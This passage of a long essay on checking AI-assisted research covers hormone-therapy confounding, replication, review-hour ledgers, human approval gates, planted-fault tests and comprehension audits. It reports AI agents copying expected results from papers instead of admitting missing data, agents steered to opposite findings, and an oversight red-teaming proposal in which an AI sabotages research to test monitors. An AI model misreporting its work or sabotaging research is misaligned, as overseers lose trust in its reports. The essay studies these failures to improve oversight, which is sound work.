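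The result rules out a guarantee that covers all possible texts, so Lean's acceptance alone doesn't show that a translation is faithful. It does not imply that any particular translation is wrong, or that people and programs can't verify the translation of an ordinary theorem. Similarly, programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. A translator could also decline whenever it is unsure, but it would then refuse some texts that it could have translated.

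In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations preserved the meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of that book's target statements, and Lean had accepted the code, but the user could not find a single accurate translation. This is one person's judgment of one book.

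Formal proof still removes a lot of human checking. For one theorem, a mathematician can often read just the formal statement and its definitions, and leave thousands of lines of proof to Lean. Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out in *From Formulation to Articulation* that it can be difficult to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and that a formal proof does not support claims that appear only in the written paper.

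### Hormone therapy and the heart

A badly posed question can mislead a whole field for years. Doctors prescribe hormone therapy to relieve symptoms of menopause, and in the 1980s and 1990s many also hoped it would protect the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. A 1998 pooled analysis of many observational studies found that women on the therapy had about a third less coronary heart disease, with a relative risk of 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for estrogen with progestin.

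The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years of follow-up, it reported that the risk of coronary heart disease was 29% higher with hormones. The data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 63%, so the size of the harm was uncertain, but there was no sign of a one-third reduction.

The epidemiology article *Point* traces the contradiction to when each kind of study started following women. The trial followed them from their first dose, while the observational studies began with women already taking hormones, most of whom were past an early period of higher risk. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were mostly missing from the comparison.

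This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 women are vulnerable, and each year 20% of the vulnerable women who have not yet had a heart attack have their first. A drug raises that risk to 60% in the first year of use and does nothing after that.

| Heart attacks | 1,000 women who start the drug | 1,000 women who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Years 2 and 3 | about 14 | about 29 |
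| All three years | about 74 | about 49 |

Over three years, the drug raises the risk of a heart attack by about half. But a study that enrolls women after the first year and counts only new heart attacks will find 14 among 940 users and 29 among 980 non-users. The drug will seem to roughly halve the risk, although it only does harm. Most of the vulnerable users had heart attacks in the first year, so the users who remain are healthier than the women they are compared with.

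Real trials show a similar pattern over time. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes a trial of hormones in women who already had coronary disease. The trial found a 52% higher risk of coronary events with hormones in the first year, a 33% lower risk in years four and five, and no difference overall. The later years include only women who were still being followed and had not had a coronary event, so randomization no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. The later drop in risk could reflect differences between the groups or a real but delayed benefit.

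In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues tested the explanation on data from the Nurses' Health Study, one of the large observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They treated the data as a series of trials. In each one, they took women who were not using hormones, compared those who then started with those who did not, and followed both groups from that point. The results were much closer to those of the randomized trial. They attributed most of the remaining difference to the length of follow-up and to how long after menopause the women had started hormones.

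*Point* reports that the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative agreed with the trial on coronary disease once the researchers grouped women by how long they had been taking hormones. The data had been adequate, but the original analyses compared women who were on hormones with women who weren't, while a patient deciding whether to start needed to know what happens to women who start. Timing may not explain the whole gap between the observational and trial results, since women who choose hormones may also differ from other women in health and income.

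### Would replication expose the error?

Many scientists would say that errors like this don't last, because other researchers repeat the work and discard wrong results. The hormone case partly supports this view. A randomized trial overturned the consensus by answering the original question with new data, which is a replication in the full sense.

But the observational studies had been replicating one another for years. Each new study that enrolled current users repeated the same omission, so their agreement showed only that the omission had a consistent effect. That effect persisted in later studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* found 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019. Together they still put the risk of a heart attack 21% lower among users, with a narrow margin of error (16% to 25%). The additional studies had made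 the estimate more precise, but it still disagreed with the trial.

That comparison is imperfect because women in the trials were older and had more underlying illness than women in the observational studies. The two kinds of study also sometimes agree, as both found more blood clots in the veins among women on hormones. A replication is informative if its result would be different when the shared assumption is false, but a second study of current users would get the same result either way.

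AI agents make the other kind of replication easy. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first found depression scores 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D (*p* = 0.0006), and the second found essentially no relationship (*p* = 0.855).

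The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's range runs from 0.050 points less to 0.060 points more. That includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. But someone who read only the first paper would come away with the opposite impression from someone who read only the second. Fa and Culjak conclude that more analysis of the same data can't replace an experiment designed to tell the explanations apart.

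Agents that work separately may still make the same choices, just as different AI models often give the same wrong answer. The agents in Fujimura's five runs could not see each other's work, yet four of the five studies used annual satellite embeddings. If ten agents used the same inventory to replicate a wetland study, all ten replications would contain the inventory's errors.

Even when replication works, it can be slow. The trial that corrected the hormone studies followed 16,000 women for about five years, and doctors kept prescribing hormones in the meantime.

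### Criticizing the question before the study runs

Finding a bad question costs less before anyone has answered it. In Fujimura's runs, each critique cost about $2. The critic raised 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. The critiques changed a comparison or a measure in every run but never changed which question the agent chose.

The rules made a change of question unlikely. The critic saw the five candidates without their scores, and the instructions told the agent not to adopt or drop a candidate because of the critic's ranking or its ideas for new topics. Fujimura made no runs without a critic, so it's unclear how much the changes improved the papers. In the weather study, the critic named the weakness beforehand and the agent accepted the point, but the reviewer still found the weakness in the draft, which suggests that the critic's help had limits.

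The instructions had more influence than the critic. During development, the same research model had chosen to study workflow caches when its assigned field was computer science. Fujimura then removed the field and added one sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the agent's next 15 candidate questions were about such problems. He changed other instructions at the same time, so this was not a controlled test, but it suggests that anyone who wants better questions from an agent should start with its instructions.

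Epidemiologists have a more specific method, which grew partly out of cases like hormone therapy. Before they analyze existing records, they describe the target trial, the randomized experiment they would run to answer their question if they could. They specify who could enter, what the two groups would do, and when follow-up would begin. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* notes that the early hormone studies did not properly match any such trial. Anyone who had described one would have had to decide when a woman enters the study, and would probably have chosen the day she starts the drug.

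Researchers can also test a design much as they test code by planting faults. They invent data in which their claim is false, run the planned analysis on it, and see whether the analysis still supports the claim. In the invented hormone example, the drug is purely harmful but the comparison of current users shows a benefit, so a researcher who ran this test beforehand would know not to trust the design. Fujimura's run 018 applied the same kind of test to real data by shuffling the embeddings.

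This method is best at catching designs that fix the answer or compare the wrong groups. It is worse at catching a poor measure, because whoever invents the data will usually build in the same mistaken assumption. If the agent that studied personality traits had simulated a cheerful model, it would probably have simulated one that uses cheerful words. Africa saw the problem because he had his own idea of what a personality trait is, and the agent's word list did not match it.

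## How much human checking remains, and can it be made to work?

Someone who knows what a study is for can catch mistakes that no log, test or rerun reveals, but checking a result takes time. The checker has four jobs. They have to find the run, data and code behind a reported number, rerun the code, judge whether it does what the author says it does, and judge the question and interpretation by asking whether a correct answer would support the author's conclusion. Auditability practices shorten some of these jobs far more than others.

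| Job | Practices that help | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | Provenance links, labeled result files, a list of what each file contains | Numbers that the links don't cover |
| Rerunning it | A script that reruns everything, stored data, fixed software versions | Very little, if the script works |
| Judging the implementation | A written description of each step, tests whose expected answers come from an independent source | Comparing the code with the description and checking the tests |
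| Judging the question and interpretation | A description of the ideal experiment, a trial run on invented data | Nearly all of it |

Finding and rerunning are mostly clerical, so good records and software can take over most of the work. People still have to do some of the finding, since the tracing program described earlier left half of the properly supported numbers for a person to look up. The practices in the last row mainly improve the judgment, and may slow it down.

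### An invented ledger

This ledger uses invented hours for a team that used to produce 10 results a month and now produces 100 with the help of AI agents.

| Hours | Without records | With good records | Quick approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rerunning it | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Judging the implementation | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Judging the question and interpretation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
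| Total for one result | 10 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Total for 10 results | 100 | 43 | 5 |
| Total for 100 results | 1,000 | 430 | 50 |

Good records reduce the checking time per result by 57%. Most of the saving comes from finding and rerunning. Judging the implementation also takes an hour less, because the checker no longer has to work out which version of the code produced the number. But the team now has ten times as many results, so its total checking time rises from 100 hours to 430. Even if finding and rerunning took no time at all, 100 results would still need 400 hours. If the team still has only 100 hours, it can check about 23 results properly.

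The last column shows the theatrical version, in which a checker spends half an hour per result, sees that the script reproduces the number, glances at the code and approves. This looks like a saving of 95%, and the team's total falls from 100 hours to 50 while its output grows tenfold. Nearly all of the extra saving comes from skipping the two kinds of judgment. At the recommended reading speed of 200 lines an hour, 12 minutes is enough to read only 40 lines of code. The approval looks the same in the record as one that took 4.3 hours, so a manager who compares hours per approved result would conclude that the quick checker is better.

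The ledger also assumes small programs, since its two hours of reading cover only about 400 lines. One careful reading of the 10,000-line experiment discussed earlier takes 50 hours with or without records. Excellent records would therefore cut the total only from 57 hours to about 52, a saving of less than a tenth.

### What journals have measured

The American Journal of Political Science has published figures on how long its checks take. The *AJPS Verification Policy* requires authors whose papers are accepted to supply the materials others need to verify every analytic result. Archive staff outside the journal then rerun the analyses. *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?*, a 2017 Inside Higher Ed article by the journal's editor and two data specialists, reports that each manuscript took 8 person-hours on average, including preparing the files for public release. The process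 added a median of 53 days to publication. Authors spent much of that time correcting their files, which they resubmitted 1.7 times on average.

By 2019 checking took roughly six hours per manuscript, and only 10% of submissions passed without revision, according to *Political Science*, part of the documentation for the reproducible-research platform Whole Tale.

The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* had a graduate student do similar checks. In *Lessons from a Decade of Replications*, Eubank (2016) estimated that each paper took about six hours and cost about $180. Of 24 papers he checked between 2012 and 2015, only four needed no changes. In 14, the results in the paper differed from the output of the authors' code. Some differences were probably rounding errors, but others were wrong signs, mislabeled coefficients or incorrect numbers of observations.

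The ledger's five hours for finding and rerunning are therefore close to what these journals spend, although the journals' checkers start from files that authors have already gathered. Those hours cover only a limited check. Eubank considers searching every paper's code line by line for errors too expensive. The editor of the *American Journal of Political Science* and his coauthors reported that verification had revealed few major research flaws and had mostly ensured that the materials were complete and that somebody else could run them.

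The American Economic Association (AEA) has shown that such checking doesn't require an experienced researcher. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing*, its checking team has received about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019 and written 4,470 reports on them. Undergraduates do almost all of the checks after about 20 hours of training.

### How long judgment takes

In a much larger project, reported in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026), teams reran published studies, looked for coding errors, and tested whether the results held up under other reasonable choices, such as a different sample or different control variables. On average, a team worked on 13 different days and wrote a 19-page report. According to *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a paper about testing AI agents on such work, 347 social scientists helped reproduce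 110 papers, or about three per paper.

Days are a rough measure, since some teams may have worked only an hour or two on many of them, and many participants came to learn. Still, the figure suggests that four hours is too little time to make both kinds of judgment about a paper in a leading journal.

Checking takes longer when it turns up errors. About 8% of the teams worked on more than 100 days, typically because they had found major errors and had to go back and forth with the original authors. A checker who is short of time therefore has a reason not to look too closely. The ledger leaves this out because it assumes that sound and unsound results take equally long to check.

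According to the paper's abstract, more than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible. In the reanalyses, which took more effort than rerunning, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. One percentage is of claims and the other of estimates, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that a successful rerun often leaves open whether a result depends on one particular analytical choice.

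Disputes about implementation are also easier to settle than disputes about interpretation. After the original authors replied, some disagreement remained over 23% of the articles. Most of it was about whether the reanalyses were valid. Nobody still disputed that the coding errors existed, though some disputed their importance. A second competent reader can usually confirm that a program dropped the wrong patients, but may not agree on which control variables belong in a model.

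### Measurements with AI assistance

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how much of this work AI can do. In *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025), two people using an AI assistant each took about one hour to reproduce a study that had taken a researcher 33 hours in earlier work. The size of the saving is uncertain because the comparison covers one study and two users, and the 33 hours came from a different person. The ledger's 0.3 hours for finding and rerunning is more optimistic, but using a full hour instead would only raise the total for 100 results from 430 hours to 500.

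*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compared an AI system with a human team that spent about 45 hours rewriting the analysis of a 1996 paper. The two did about equally well overall. The human team found that the 1996 paper left some details open, such as how its author had built a scale for racism, and saw a risk of "force-fitting" the analysis until the numbers matched. The study recommends that people assess the AI's results and give guidance when something is ambiguous, which is part of judging the implementation. It reports how long the human replication took, but not how long such guidance would take.

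The largest test measured accuracy, not hours. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the anonymized data and code of 54 papers and asked for 221 results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and got every result right for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the results right, and every result for 35.8% of the papers. These rates are for studies with stable results, because the researchers kept only those that came out the same in three manual runs. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing.

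Eigner and colleagues report that the three mathematical tools in their checking system took 39, 33 and 19 seconds to check two short claims. A person still had to decide what 0.37 meant in the second claim. The researchers have not measured how much human time their method saves or adds.

None of these studies timed the two kinds of judgment separately for an AI-produced result, so the four hours in the ledger are based on reading speeds from code review and on guesswork. A team planning its checking would have to time its own people.

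### Decisions at fixed points

One way to save people's attention is to ask them only for the decisions that software can't make. Eigner and colleagues' framework asks for decisions at four points. Before the run, a person states the claims, what counts as success, and how to read any ambiguous wording. After the tools have run, the person reviews the interpretations the system chose by its default rules. After an audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch between a claim and the code that checked it. The options are to try again, accept and label the mismatch, change the claim openly, or stop and list what is missing. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts.

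In between, the records determine how much human attention each claim gets. A person looks at a claim if it has two possible readings, the tools disagree about it, a tool refutes it or gives an inconclusive result, there is a serious mismatch, or the code covers only part of it. Claims proved by several different kinds of tool get less attention. In the published example, both claims would have needed a person. One was the ambiguous maximum. The other, that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*, was true and fully proved by two tools, but the third tool's check relied on a step that appeared only in a comment. Two claims are too few to show how much work the sorting saves.

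An experiment with AI-written social science offers some evidence that human decisions at fixed points help. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete studies on four population datasets. In 100 of the 200 runs, the agents did everything themselves. In the rest, fixed code prepared the data and computed the estimates, and a human had to approve the work after each of three steps: choosing the question, choosing the method for establishing cause and effect, and deciding whether to publish. Three experts who did not know which system had produced each study found critical failures in 72% of the unrestricted runs and 16% of the restricted ones.

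A smaller experiment of 80 runs separated the gates from the fixed code.

| Runs with a critical failure (20 runs per cell) | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The gates seem to have helped in both rows, but the differences are only three and five runs, with 20 runs per cell, and could be chance. Fixed code seems to have helped at least as much.

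Part of the gain in the main experiment came from stopping bad studies. With the gates, 35% of the runs still lacked a credible way to establish causation, but a flawed run counted as a failure only if it went forward. In one run, the agents studied whether a rural health insurance program in China had reduced inflammation. The people it covered and the comparison group were already on different trends before the program started. The AI reviewers played this down in early drafts, and the person at the last gate refused to publish the study.

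That is a good use of a gate, but the study does not show how much attention a gate needs, because Zhu and colleagues did not record how long anyone spent at one. They also mention "approval agents" at the gates, so it is unclear how much of each decision a person made.

They also offer a formula for how to divide a person's effort between one step's gate and general oversight of the whole project:

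share of effort for the gate = (1/*a*) × ln(*c* × *n* × *a* / *z*)

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces at that step, *a* is how productive effort at the gate is, and *z* is how productive general oversight is. The quantity *c* is larger when the candidates are closer in quality, which in this model makes them more work to coordinate. With the invented values *c* = 1, *a* = 3 and *z* = 2, the best share is about 14% for one candidate, 67% for five and 90% for ten. If *c* × *n* × *a* is no larger than *z*, the gate isn't worth having. The formula fits the ledger's main point, that more output requires more human attention. But nobody has measured these quantities, and the model leaves out fatigue, so it treats the fiftieth decision of the day as no less careful than the first.

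Fatigue is the main reason to expect that people will stop checking carefully at fixed decision points too. Users who approve 97% of permission prompts could learn to approve every mismatch report. The best remedy is to keep the decisions rare and give people something to compare, since the same users reject 39% of an agent's plans. It also helps to ask for decisions before people see the results. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the person chose the question and approved the method without seeing the estimates, so an attractive result could not influence either decision.

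Sorting can also miss unsound results. Suppose that 30 of the ledger's 100 results are unsound, and that the flags work as well as the terminal agents' checks on their own solutions. They would mark about 18 of the unsound results and 7 of the 70 sound ones. If a person judges only those 25, the team needs about 130 hours instead of 430, which is close to its old total. But 12 unsound results remain among the 75 that nobody has judged. The team can estimate how many remain by also judging 10 of the 75 at random, which takes another 40 hours and has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 12.

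### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Planted errors can show whether the remaining human checks still work. Someone changes a correct result to make it wrong, sends it to the reviewers with their ordinary work, and records whether they object. If one in 20 results is a plant, reviewing the plants adds about 5% to review time. The plants also take time to make, and they must be carefully removed before anyone relies on them.

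The catch rate also gives an estimate of the real faults that reviewers missed:

real faults in total ≈ real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found

If reviewers find 12 real faults and 6 of 10 planted ones, there were probably about 20 real faults, and 8 remain. This estimate is crude because, with only ten planted faults, the true catch rate could easily be from 31% to 83%, which would mean between 14 and 38 real faults. If reviewers found 60 of 100 planted faults, the range would narrow to between 17 and 24. The estimate is also only right if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and many are probably harder.

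A few cases with known answers can reveal a failure that is not visible in the overall score. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study of AI agents, also giving Claude Code the published paper raised its overall accuracy slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5%. On the ten impossible tasks, however, accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, as the agent often copied the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that data or code were missing. People may also stop checking when they can see the answer, as with the nurses who shared the expected dose.

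The researchers also asked the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the paper. Claude Code then got 70% of the impossible tasks right. It had the paper in this test too, so the request itself doesn't seem to have lowered its score further. Codex's score fell from 90% with the paper alone to 60%. Each percentage comes from ten tasks repeated three times, so the evidence for small differences is weak.

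AI developers could run such tests on their own oversight. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether anyone or anything notices. Bodkin and colleagues read it as mainly testing automated monitors, not whether the people involved understand the work.

Planting faults can become less effective over time, like any other check. Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted faults, or the team may plant only easy ones so that its catch rate looks good. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the faults, preferably real ones that were found late, recreated in new work. A reviewer who approves everything will miss every planted fault and lower the catch rate, so this check is harder to fake than a log or a signature. But the planted-fault experiments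 described earlier tested people only once, so they can't show whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert or only annoys them.

### Making one person answerable

Another approach is to make a named person answer for each result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes. This is encouraging because accountability needs no new software, but putting a person's name on a form does not guarantee that they will feel accountable.

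Authors at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* knew that the journal would examine their files, but 20 of the 24 packages still needed changes. This suggests that knowing about a later check isn't enough. Eubank had no comparison group, so the warning may have prevented other errors.

Accountability can also make the record worse. The surgical staff who ticked boxes to avoid explaining themselves to a manager did so because they were held accountable for completing the form.

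The person responsible for a result also has to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. An OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Making such a person take the blame for mistakes gives the company somebody to punish but doesn't make it more likely to catch them. Bodkin and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

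A signature is probably the easiest of these measures to turn into a ritual. To prevent that, signers should have to answer for what they understood, and what they signed should be compared with the time they had. In the ledger, a proper check takes 4.3 hours, so someone who spends 150 hours a month only on checking can properly examine about 35 results. If that person approves 100, at least 65 did not get a full check. This comparison takes almost no effort and would have exposed the ledger's quick approvals. It can't detect someone who takes the full time but reads carelessly, so it works best together with planted faults.

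### Asking people to explain their work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies that develop the most advanced AI, test understanding more directly. Independent auditors choose a substantial piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible for it. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate.

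Participants may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. Each important aspect of the work needs at least one participant who can explain it. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the decisions made, and good familiarity with the findings. Participants don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does internally, since the field often can't either. The auditors grade what people understood when they approved the work, so participants must say if they learned something only afterward.

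If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the problem is fixed. After repeated failures, the unit would be suspended from releasing anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The company can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

The auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they take a sample. If a fraction *f* of the work would fail and they choose *n* pieces at random, then:

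chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 22 audits, the chance of finding at least one failure is 90% if one piece in ten would fail. The same chance takes 45 audits if one in twenty would fail, and nine are enough if one in four would. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a company has lost track of much of its work, but it is unlikely to find a single piece that nobody understands.

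No company has yet piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time needed to give the auditors access. Together that is about 52 hours per audit, as long as it takes to judge 13 results in the ledger. But a single audited piece may consist of hundreds of saved code changes spread over many pull requests, so an audit could take less time than reading all of the code.

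Staff could turn the audits into theater by cramming or rehearsing answers. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the short notice leaves little time to study, that auditors can depart from their agenda when an answer sounds rehearsed, and that a failure must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. These measures should help, but an individual may be safe from punishment while the whole unit's release depends on the meeting, so colleagues will want that person to pass. The auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the company should not choose its own auditors and that a separate board should oversee them.

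A harder problem is to tell a good audit from a weak one. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, either the staff understood their work or the audit couldn't detect ignorance. They would have two auditors grade separately and would want at least 90% agreement, but both auditors could be too lenient and still agree. Known cases would help here too. The organizers could send in a few volunteers who had read only an AI-written summary of the work, without telling the auditors which ones they were. If the auditors passed these volunteers, a pass would be weak evidence that the staff understood their work.

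Even a good audit would leave scientific judgment largely unchecked. It tests whether people understand the implementation and how they reached the result. Under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgment are not failures of comprehension, and auditors would only note them as recommendations. Researchers who compared the wrong groups of women in a hormone study could explain every line of their code and pass. An auditor could begin to check scientific judgment by asking what result would have shown the claim to be false. If nobody can describe one, the auditor has reason to doubt the study itself as well as the team's understanding of it.
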